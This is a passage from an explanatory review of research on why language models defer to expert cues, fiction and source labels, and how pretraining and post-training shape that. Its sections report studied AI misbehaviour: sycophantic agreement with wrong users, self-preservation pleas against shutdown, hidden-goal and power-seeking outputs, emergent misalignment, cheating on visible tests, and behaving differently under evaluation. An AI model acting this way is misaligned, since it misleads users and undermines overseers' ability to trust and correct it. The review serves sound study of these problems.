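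Models can also keep track of where a false claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a marked part of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. When the model's answer agreed with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also decoded the network's internal activity into the words it made likely, and words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared more often than when the prompt contained no false fact. So the model treated the claim roughly as reported speech.

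Sutradhar and Roger add that models act on false facts more when the facts are in a narrative style. News reports and witness statements are narratives too, so this finding doesn't show that fiction misleads models. A detailed account with no sign of being invented gives a reader more reason to believe it than a bare assertion does.

### What if the training text is labelled as untrue?

Slocum and colleagues came close to testing whether a model trained on fiction takes it for fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented a false claim as true, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually then treated the claim as true, using it in other tasks and defending it in debate.

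The researchers then added warnings to the documents. One said that the text was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false, another listed the false parts, and a third called it "a fake document from Makebelievistan". In other versions, they told the model to pretend that the content was true. They tried both the warnings and the instructions to pretend on chats as well as documents.

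| Training text | With a warning that it is false | With an instruction to pretend |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less belief in blatant falsehoods only | No belief in blatant falsehoods, partial belief in others |
| Chats | Less belief in blatant falsehoods only | No belief in any of the claims |

A blatant falsehood here is something like gravity following an inverse cube law. The warnings made little or no difference for a plausible one, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. Yet the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them, so recognising a frame and learning in line with it are evidently different abilities.

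Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend worked in chats, when a warning on documents didn't, because it directs what the model learns into a role-playing part of its processing and leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. This is a guess based on how the models answered. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the false claims, so the model only had to learn to repeat them on request. But the longer warnings on documents also summarised the claims in advance, and the models still came to believe the plausible ones. The chat format probably matters too, because a chat model has had a lot of practice treating a system prompt as an instruction for the current conversation and very little applying a preamble to the document below it.

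These labels are also quite unlike the signs of fiction in a novel. The documents read as sincere reporting after the first line, while a novel has invented characters, reported thoughts and dialogue on nearly every page. People also write about novels, so the training text contains many statements that Hogwarts is a school in a series of books. A model could therefore learn to tell fiction from fact by training on ordinary novels and still treat a fake news article with a disclaimer as true.

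Sutradhar and Roger tested part of this separation with the prompt "Is e real or fictional? It is", where e is the name of a place, company or substance. They compared the probability of "real" for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, some famous, such as Hogwarts, and others newly invented, such as the Ondari River. The original model distinguished the two groups. Models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact lost much of this ability, although the names were unrelated to that fact. A model fine-tuned on documents about many facts, with each document's fact stated beforehand in the prompt, kept most of it. Fine-tuning on sincere-looking text about things that don't exist therefore seems to make models worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones in general, unless the context marks where the claim comes from.

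Fiction also makes it hard to decide what counts as a correct answer. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional cities, drugs and words as neither true nor false, because the things they refer to don't exist. It separates these from statements about newly invented things, since a model has probably seen many of the fictional ones in training. A definition of a word in Dothraki, a language made up for a television series, can be right or wrong by the standards of that series. If a classifier has only two categories, true and false, either label would be misleading.

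### First, second and third person

The grammatical person of a scenario also affects its distance from the model. "What would you say?" is a question about the model's own conduct, "What should I say?" is a request for advice, and "What would she say?" is a request to predict someone else's words. What people say, what they advise others to say, and the answers rewarded in post-training can all differ, so the statistical explanation gives some reason to expect different replies to the three questions.

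Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used all three versions. They adapted scenarios from an earlier study of politeness in people. In one, somebody bakes a cake and asks a person who knows about baking how it tasted. The scenario gives the taster's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks a reply from four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both kind and informative about a one-star cake tend to choose something indirect, such as "not amazing".

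Murthy and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of polite speech to the choices. One parameter, φ, ranges from 0 for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind to 1 for one who wants to seem purely informative. Across models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, φ was about 0.2 higher in versions that reasoned before answering than in versions that did not. The analysis used a separate baseline for each grammatical person, so the effect of reasoning doesn't depend on treating the three persons as identical. But the main estimates average over all three, so they don't show how much difference grammatical person makes.

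These prompts also differ in more than grammatical person. The third-person version asks what the taster "would be most likely to say", while the first-person version asks what the user "should" say. The second-person version begins the taster's opinion with "Suppose", which makes it a hypothetical as well. If a model had been blunter in one version, it might have been responding to the pronoun, to the difference between a prediction and advice, or to the word "Suppose".

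There is some indirect evidence that a model represents at least some traits in a similar way whether it is describing a character or speaking as one. The "evil" direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from third-person stories also worked in dialogue. This result doesn't show whether the model would judge a bad cake differently as the taster, the taster's adviser or an onlooker. To find out, researchers would have to keep the verb and the question fixed and change only the pronouns.

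## Does the sensitivity come from the pretraining text?

The strongest evidence that models learn from their pretraining text to use cues comes from experiments that change the text and train a model on it. Estimating which documents contributed most to a finished model's output takes less compute but is less conclusive. Similarity between models' behavior and human writing is the weakest evidence, because post-training could also have produced it.

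In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a model that handles both images and text rated the credibility of eight news brands much as the website Media Bias/Fact Check does, with a correlation of 0.88. With only eight brands, the uncertainty range is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show why the ratings agree. The model could have learned from how web writers treat each brand, from the published ratings themselves, or from post-training graders who preferred answers that cite reputable brands.

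Some resemblances to pretraining text are harder to dismiss. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded it. But they also say it is often hard to decide whether a behaviour counts as evidence for their account. People are also more likely to notice a striking resemblance than the lack of one.

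### Labelling the training text

The oldest experiments attach a label to each piece of training text, which tells the model something it would otherwise have to infer. For Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, the label was a control code that named the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text labelled in this way, so that it learned

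p(x | c) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

where x is a text and c its code. Given the opening "A knife", the model continued with screaming and a weeping spider after the Horror code, and with praise for a useful kitchen tool after the Reviews code.

The label for many web pages was the page's address, and the model learned to use parts of the address separately. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses, differing only in the year, for a story about an American president meeting the British prime minister. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018.

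Keskar and colleagues also used the model with Bayes' rule to estimate which source a sentence probably came from. "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon" both had the same science forum among their three most likely sources. The researchers warn that this kind of attribution doesn't measure truth, since competing claims often appear in the same places. Many authority cues probably also accompany claims on both sides of an argument.

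CTRL always had a code, so it can't show what happens without one. It also provides little evidence about judgements of quality. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) studied these in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by labelling text as good or bad. In one experiment, they used a classifier to score every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of training text for offensiveness, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score. The small model they trained on this text saw all the offensive sentences, but after the "good" marker its output had an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Adding the markers only for the last 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens of training was much less effective.

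Unlike the markers in that experiment, which came from a classifier, web addresses come with the documents. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left the name out for the last 10%. They scored the model only on predicting the document, not the address. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens of text.

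This model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests with no address in the prompt, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. This result depended on the final phase of training without addresses. A model that saw an address on every document until the end of training averaged 50.3% on prompts without one.

Adding a web address to the prompt changed the answers further. On the same common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan (a forum known for offensive posts) and 60.9% with the address of a children's trivia site. Invented addresses chosen to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, also raised the average score over the ten tests, by 0.5 points for the labelled model and 0.1 for the ordinary one.

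That comparison between the two models is the most useful for explaining cues, because Gao and colleagues changed the training text and then measured sensitivity to a cue. Labelling the documents by source apparently made the model respond more to a source in the prompt. However, half a point is a small gain, and they trained each model only once. Their other comparison supports the same conclusion, since starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made both models' output less toxic, but had a larger effect on the labelled model. The ordinary model must therefore have learned something about Wikipedia from unlabelled text.

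Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page had the same meaningless label, and the model did just as well on the tests without a label in the prompt. For training, the labels only had to show which documents belonged together. But this can't explain why factquizmaster.com works in a prompt, since no training document came from there. The model must have used the words in the name, much as it might use the words "verified source" in a note it has never seen before.

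### What do labels teach a model to ignore?

A label also reduces the need to infer a document's type from its wording, as Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated artificial sentences from grammars with five levels, each with two possible sets of rules, giving 32 combinations. The labels showed which rules were chosen at none, one, three or all five levels. Half the training sentences had labels, and the other half had blanks in the same positions.

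When the researchers supplied the labels at test time, the labelled models predicted the next token much better. Without labels, all the models did about equally well on average, but there was a large difference at the start of a sentence. The table shows how often models completed a sentence grammatically from its first few tokens, with no label.

| Levels labelled in training | First 5 tokens given | First 10 tokens given | First 25 tokens given |
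|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Classifiers fitted to the models' internal activity showed the same pattern. For models trained with three or five levels labelled, the classifiers did hardly better than chance at identifying which rules were in force after five tokens. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap had closed.

Ordinary web text rarely has a reliable label. If the artificial grammars are a fair guide, this is one reason models become good at using small hints, such as a title or a once-upon-a-time opening. In Andreas's encyclopedia, too, the network learned to identify the type of author without labels. The labelling experiments show that a model can learn to use a signal of source, but a consistent label in a fixed position is much easier to learn from than a mention of a professor halfway through a paragraph.

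Other follow-ups compare different kinds of labels. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with a full URL or a finely graded quality score in front of each document needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), which compares URLs, quality scores, and topic and format labels, cautions that such labels can't capture the full complexity of natural language. If detail also matters for cues in prompts, "according to an expert" may be less useful to a model than the name of a particular journal.

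### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

None of these labels had to indicate whether a text was true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could learn that one source is more reliable than another. They further trained Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. The training text also included definitions, each linking an alias to a person and beginning with one of two random six-character tags.

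Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a reliable definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. The text didn't explain the tags, so the model could discover the difference only by comparing definitions with answers, which were in separate documents.

In the next stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using the same two tags but no questions or answers. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The improvement was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. Since both tags were random strings, the model must have learned to treat them differently in the first stage.

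They also tested less accurate tags. When the tags were right half the time, the model didn't distinguish between them. When they were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag. This looks a lot like deferring to an expert who is usually right but happens to be wrong, and it arose only from next-token prediction on text in which one source was right more often.

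In a test that asked for the person's name, however, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one, although it did better with the reliable tag than the new one when the researchers combined the two stages of training.

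The experiment also concerns what a model absorbs during training, whereas an authority cue in a prompt affects an answer immediately. The tag accompanying a definition apparently influenced what the model learned, but a classifier could not identify that tag from the model's activity while it was answering. This influence on learning could explain why a model's answers reflect claims from Wikipedia more than claims from 4chan, but it doesn't directly explain why adding the word "professor" to a question changes the answer.

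A source label can also affect how many facts a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of biographical information they stored per parameter. An eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, each of which the model saw 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of people sampled from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in training. Adding the junk reduced the amount the models stored from the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20, even though they saw those biographies as often as before.

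Putting one special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two. If the model saw each useful biography 300 times, the token removed the loss entirely. The training included no explanation that the token marked valuable text. However, "useful" here means repeated rather than true, so a widely copied rumour would presumably benefit in the same way as an encyclopedia article.

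### From one topic to another

Learning that a source is reliable on one topic helps a model with other topics only if the training text links those topics. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that sources which are usually right share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to treat them as a group. One guess about the writer would then affect many answers, as the latent-variable account predicts.

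An experiment tested this idea on artificial arithmetic. Each line of the training text named an agent and gave an equation, and every operator had a true and a false meaning. For one operator, the true answer for 3 and 2 might be 5 (addition) and the false answer 1 (subtraction). Some agents appeared with all four operators and others with only three. The experiment then tested how the model completed equations that paired the second group of agents with the fourth operator.

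In one version of the corpus, two of the fully observed agents usually used the true meanings for every operator and a third usually used the false ones. The small transformer trained on this text gave true answers for a new agent who had been truthful on the first three operators, and false answers for one who had been untruthful on them. In the other version, each fully observed agent was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between agents. The new agents' lines were unchanged, but the model gave false answers for the new agent who had been truthful on the first three operators.

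Because the researchers changed only what the other agents wrote, this is good evidence that the structure of a corpus determines whether trust spreads. Joshi and colleagues could also read both the true and the false answer from the network's activity, whichever agent the line named. The true answer was readable at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, compared with about 46% and 25% for controls. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one, which suggests how a role could change an answer without removing any knowledge.

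The arithmetic data makes the task easy, though. A token at the start of every line identifies the agent, and the truthful agents are truthful about everything. On the web, a reader usually has to guess who is writing, and someone who is careful about medicine may be careless about economics. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a real model to be truthful on some topics made it somewhat more truthful on others, but that change came after pretraining.

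### What if the text describes AI differently?

The experiment closest to ordinary pretraining concerns role assignment. The latent-variable account predicts that when a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model will draw on what its training text says about AI systems. Much of that text describes systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

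Tice and colleagues compared four models trained on different text. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad one, such as making a successor system secretly loyal to itself. They based the generated documents on one set of questions and held out another set, drawn from textbooks.

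| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions related to the generated documents | Bad choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI affected the models' choices. The most impressive result is the drop from 40% to 6% on the separate questions, because memorising answers to those scenarios can't explain it.

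But the well-behaved examples had a much larger effect than the badly behaved ones, even though the two sets of generated documents were about the same size. The well-behaved examples lowered the log odds of a bad choice by about 2.1, while the badly behaved ones raised them by only about 0.2, and not at all on the separate questions. The model trained on ordinary text made bad choices 45% of the time, slightly less than chance. That rate should have been far higher if the web already contained so many stories about dangerous AI that a few more made little difference. Tice and colleagues suggest instead that the good examples were more instructive because they often showed an AI considering the bad action and deciding against it.

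Adding generated documents only near the end of pretraining produced similar benefits with a tenth as many documents. This seems to conflict with Korbak and colleagues' results, although they were trying to suppress a kind of text their model had already learned to write. In either case, how often something appears in a corpus isn't enough to predict its effect.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained with well-behaved examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text, so pretraining still made a large difference. Unexpectedly, the model pretrained with badly behaved examples made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that seeing such behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct. They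 also found that adding the same kind of document late caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

These results are limited because choosing between two written options is far from what an AI agent does with real tools, and because each version of the text had only one training run. The generated documents included research papers, news reports, science fiction and film plots, so the main comparison can't show whether a model learns less about AI from a story than from a factual report.

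In a smaller experiment with the same logic, as Marks and colleagues describe it, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German. The training had included no examples of an assistant responding in German, so a description of the character was enough to change what the model did in that role.

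### Tracing role-play to documents

Researchers can't retrain a large model to test every document that may have influenced it. Instead, they can use an *influence function* to estimate how much more or less probable a given output would become if a training passage had slightly more weight. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) developed a version that works on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

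They applied it to several outputs in which an early AI assistant seemed to play a dangerous machine. In one, the assistant asked not to be shut down and claimed to enjoy living and learning. In the largest model, the passages that most influenced this output were mainly science fiction about humanlike AI, which often wanted to preserve itself. One influential passage was about a human's survival instinct. For a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, and for another output in which the assistant sought power, the most influential passages were almost all articles on the catastrophic risks of AI.

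The smallest model, with 810 million parameters, gave very different results. The passage with the most influence on its paperclip plan just repeated the word "paper". For the power-seeking output, an influential passage came from a text about the game Minecraft and mentioned gathering resources and defending yourself against hostile players. It seems that only the larger model was drawing on writing about machines with goals. Grosse and colleagues found no nearly identical sentences in the training text, so the larger model wasn't simply copying.

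This supports the idea that role-play draws on similar characters in the corpus, and it makes the paperclip goal that Claude Opus 4 named look less like a coincidence. It also suggests that fiction can shape how a model behaves when it answers as itself. But influence functions approximate the effect of small changes to a finished model, and can miss learning that depends on many parts of the network changing together. Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that if an output depended on general planning ability, the influence on it might be spread over so many passages that none stood out. The rankings are predictions about what retraining would do, and they cover only a few outputs.

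Later work tries to make tracing easier. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Khalifa and colleagues that adds an identifier to each document in the pretraining text, so the trained model can cite the source of a piece of knowledge. The four models that Tice and colleagues released could also help test tracing methods, since researchers already know how the models' training text differs and a tracing method ought to detect those differences.

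### A direct test for authority and fiction

The explanation of authority cues holds only if writers who mention an expert usually go on to agree with them, which we could check by counting. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* includes a rough, related count of how many documents in several public corpora contain both the name of a given news source and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the order in which models preferred the sources.

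This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which models give more weight to whichever names appear most often beside words for quality. It is only weak evidence against a better version, because a document may mention journalistic standards when a newspaper has fallen short of them, and famous newspapers appear more often with almost any phrase. The models' training data was also private, so the counts come from other corpora that probably overlap with it. It would be more informative to count how often writers accept or dispute what a source says.

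A direct test would then change those passages and retrain. Researchers could keep every title and name but rewrite the text so that experts are wrong as often as anyone else. They would train a control model on a corpus with the same amount of rewriting on an unrelated matter. If models defer because of what follows expert claims in the corpus, the first model should give less weight to an expert's note than the control does, even before any post-training, but know about as much about the subject. For fiction, researchers could add corrections to stories wherever a character says something false, and see whether the model starts correcting characters in new stories.

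None of the experiments on labels, tags or AI text does this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues come closest for authority, but they used random tags and toy data. One obstacle is the amount of computing required, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on H100s, a high-end Nvidia chip. Their success with documents added at the end of pretraining suggests that researchers could use less by continuing to train an existing base model on a billion or so tokens of altered text. If that model clearly learned other things from the text but still deferred to experts as much as before, the result would count against the explanation. Its deference would then need another source, such as a general tendency to favor an answer that the prompt singles out, which led models to follow hints even from a dog.

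## What does instruction tuning add?

A chat model that defers to experts may have learned to do so from human writing, the training that made it an assistant, or both. Most public chat models went through both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing one with its base version measures their combined effect. If the base version already responds to a cue, later training can't have created that response, though it may have strengthened it.

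A finished chat model can still behave much like a base model outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any role markers, it continued with the closing brackets and settings of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in such a file.

Much of what the network represents internally also survives post-training. Researchers study these representations with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into separate features, such as one for sarcasm. An autoencoder fitted to a base model usually works on the chat version too. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which under 1% of features were specific to the chat model. Such features often relate to things only a chat model has to do, like refusing requests or handling the markers of the chat format. The percentage doesn't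 measure how much behaviour changes, because a single feature for refusal could decide a whole reply.

Many developers think that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model that can write good code may still often write poor code, because its corpus contains plenty of both. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence for this view. Models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned the skill from scratch.

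### Do chat models defer more than their base versions?

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, tested the base and chat versions of two Llama models on 285 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt introduced an invented expert with a university post and stated that one wrong option was correct. The researchers tried each of the three wrong options and counted how often the model chose the one named. The table gives the results for prompts in which the question came before the expert.

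| Model | One expert, base | One expert, chat | Two experts, base | Two experts, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 36% | 76% | 61% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 85% | 81% | 90% |

A model guessing at random would pick the named option 25% of the time, and one that could answer some of the questions correctly would pick it less often. Both base models therefore followed the experts to some extent, as the statistical explanation predicts. Post-training raised the rate in all four comparisons, by 9 to 40 points.

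Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to where the claim appears, but their figures support this for only one of the two model pairs. Moving the claim to the end of the prompt raised deference by 2.6 points in the base version of Llama 3.0 and 9.6 points in the chat version. In Llama 3.1, it raised deference by 9.9 points in the base version and 8.7 in the chat version. Every prompt contained both an expert and a named answer, so the experiment can't show whether post-training increased deference to experts or only the tendency to repeat an answer that the prompt singles out.

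Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, searched the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B for the attention heads (components that move information from one token's position to another) that carry a stated wrong answer to the point where the model replies. Seven of the ten strongest were the same in both versions. To measure a head's effect, they replaced its output with what it had produced when the prompt stated no answer, and calculated how much of the shift towards the wrong answer this undid. The ten strongest heads in the chat model averaged 11.6%, and the same heads in the base model averaged 5.1%. Later heads, which retrieve an answer whether or not the prompt has suggested one, averaged about 12% in both.

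This is good evidence that post-training strengthens something the model already learned in pretraining. The doubling is probably an overestimate, though, because picking the heads that are strongest in the chat model favours the chat model. A line fitted to all the early heads gives an increase of about a third.

Post-training can also change whose words influence a model most. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. They put the paragraph in either the assistant's turn or a user's turn and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer. Base models have no chat format, so the researchers labelled the turns by hand. These are the results for one set of factual questions.

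| Model | Base, assistant's turn | Base, user's turn | Chat, assistant's turn | Chat, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 52.3% | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% | 52.7% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.7% | 68.6% | 86.0% | 84.6% |

The paragraph influenced all four base models more when it was in the assistant's turn. We might expect this from human dialogue, where people usually stand by what they have just said. Three of the four chat models were influenced more when the paragraph was in the user's turn, although for Mistral the difference on these questions was very small.

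Some of the increase may reflect obedience rather than trust, because the system prompt instructed the models to answer "based on the document". When Han and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt that the models should rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's average rate on the same questions fell by 69%, while the open models' rates hardly changed. GPT-4o apparently had the right answer available but had followed the document because of the original instruction.

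Post-training doesn't make models more sensitive to every detail of a prompt. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compared base and tuned models on multiple-choice exam questions, varying the style of the option labels. Tuning raised accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but reduced the effect of label style in only five.

### How can training reward agreement?

Human raters often prefer responses that match their own beliefs, so their feedback can reward agreement over correctness. Nguyen and colleagues credit Sharma and colleagues (2024) with tracing sycophancy to this kind of feedback, and cite Perez and colleagues (2023) as evidence that post-training tends to make sycophancy worse.

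The mathematics of preference training shows how a slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result of training with that penalty gives each response y to a prompt x the probability

p_after(y | x) ∝ p_before(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. For a choice between agreeing and disagreeing with a user, this means

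log odds after = log odds before + (r_agree − r_disagree) / β

Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time when the user is wrong (the figures here are invented). The reward model then learns a reward gap of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, training adds about 2 to the log odds of agreeing, so a model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time would now agree about 65% of the time.

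Real training only approximates this result, but the formula helps answer whether post-training creates sensitivity to a cue or reshapes it. An expert's title can affect the first term, which comes from earlier training, and it can affect the reward gap if raters prefer deference to experts over deference to strangers. The two effects add in the chat model. To separate them, researchers would need to test the base model, the chat model and the reward model with and without the title.

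Models can also learn to agree with users without any raters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small chat model from Google, on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to a problem about common divisors, always correctly, and the model praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through it. Afterwards, the model also tended to confirm wrong solutions, including to other kinds of problem. Because the user was right in every example, "agree with the user" fitted the training data as well as "agree if the user is right".

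### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a more general account of post-training, which they call the persona selection model. They claim that during pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines how the model simulates one persona, the Assistant. On this account, someone using a chat model is mainly interacting with the Assistant.

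These claims lead to a rule for predicting what training will do. Given a training example with prompt x and response y, we ask what sort of character would respond to x with y. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. A stricter version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

p_new(z) ∝ p(y | x, z) · p_old(z)

Here z is the kind of character the Assistant might be. The calculation is the same as in the knuckle example, except that a training example replaces the line about a rheumatologist. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, but they rely on the general idea.

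Some of their evidence comes from surprising generalisations. After researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only in the late nineteenth century. A person who uses the old bird names is more likely to live in that period, so the examples were evidence about when the Assistant lived. In another experiment, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents that describe it as writing code in a particular way during evaluations. The model then wrote code that way when the prompt indicated an evaluation.

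Chat models also describe themselves in ways that are common in human writing but that their developers are unlikely to have rewarded. Claude writes about "our ancestors" when it explains why people crave sugar, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported having run code on its own MacBook.

A model often uses the same features to represent the Assistant and characters in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and, in pretraining documents, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are further evidence, since they also exist before post-training. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would mostly find inherited features even if post-training had added many others.

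### The same code with and without a request

Emergent misalignment experiments test the rule more precisely, because researchers can keep the responses the same and change only the request. In the original research, GPT-4o gave malicious responses after training on insecure code that users hadn't requested, but not when the users in the training data asked for the code for educational purposes.

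To see why the request matters, suppose, again with invented figures, that a malicious programmer adds a security flaw unasked 40% of the time, while a helpful programmer leaves one by mistake 2% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of malice by 20. If the Assistant starts with a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious, three examples raise it to 89%. But if the user requested the flaw, both programmers would supply it, so the chance would stay at one in 1,000.

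The example also shows why the strict Bayesian version can't be exactly right. If each of the 6,000 samples of insecure code favoured malice by only 1.01 to 1, together they would favour it by about 10²⁶ to 1. Even that slight imbalance would settle the Assistant's character completely.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned this way on the insecure code, it was tested without the prompt. It still wrote insecure code, but the broader misbehaviour had almost disappeared. The same prompt worked for examples of cheating on tasks, and even for a dataset of unpopular tastes (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos) that had also made the model misbehave.

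The prompt's meaning mattered. A longer prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code also prevented most of the misbehaviour, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to capitalise, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. In both cases, the model didn't carry over the trait specified in the training prompt.

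A role can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish. When "You are Bob" preceded each example, the model learned the capitals but mostly not the Spanish, about as reliably as with an explicit instruction about Spanish. Before the model had been taught to associate Bob with Spanish, the name had no such effect. "You are Alice" worked less well, and they could not explain why.

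Their explanation is that the prompt makes the response less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. We can see this in the training formula for a choice between two responses. An example raises the log odds of the response it contains in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that response. If a prompt raises p from 0.02 to 0.98, this factor falls from 0.98 to 0.02. The Bayesian account gives a similar result, because a response that any character would give is not evidence for a particular character.

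Wichers and colleagues found support for this in four tests. The prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training also tended to be the best at preventing the model from learning it (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). In a fifth test, which is harder to explain, they fine-tuned a Qwen base model on code that cheats by passing only the visible test case, with prompts that requested such code. None of the prompts had made the model cheat before training, yet they still reduced how much it cheated afterwards. The researchers suggest that the base model couldn't yet follow instructions. It may have learned to do so from the same training examples, early enough for the request to account for the cheating.

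Small differences in wording can also affect how well the technique works. In the experiment with common divisors, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

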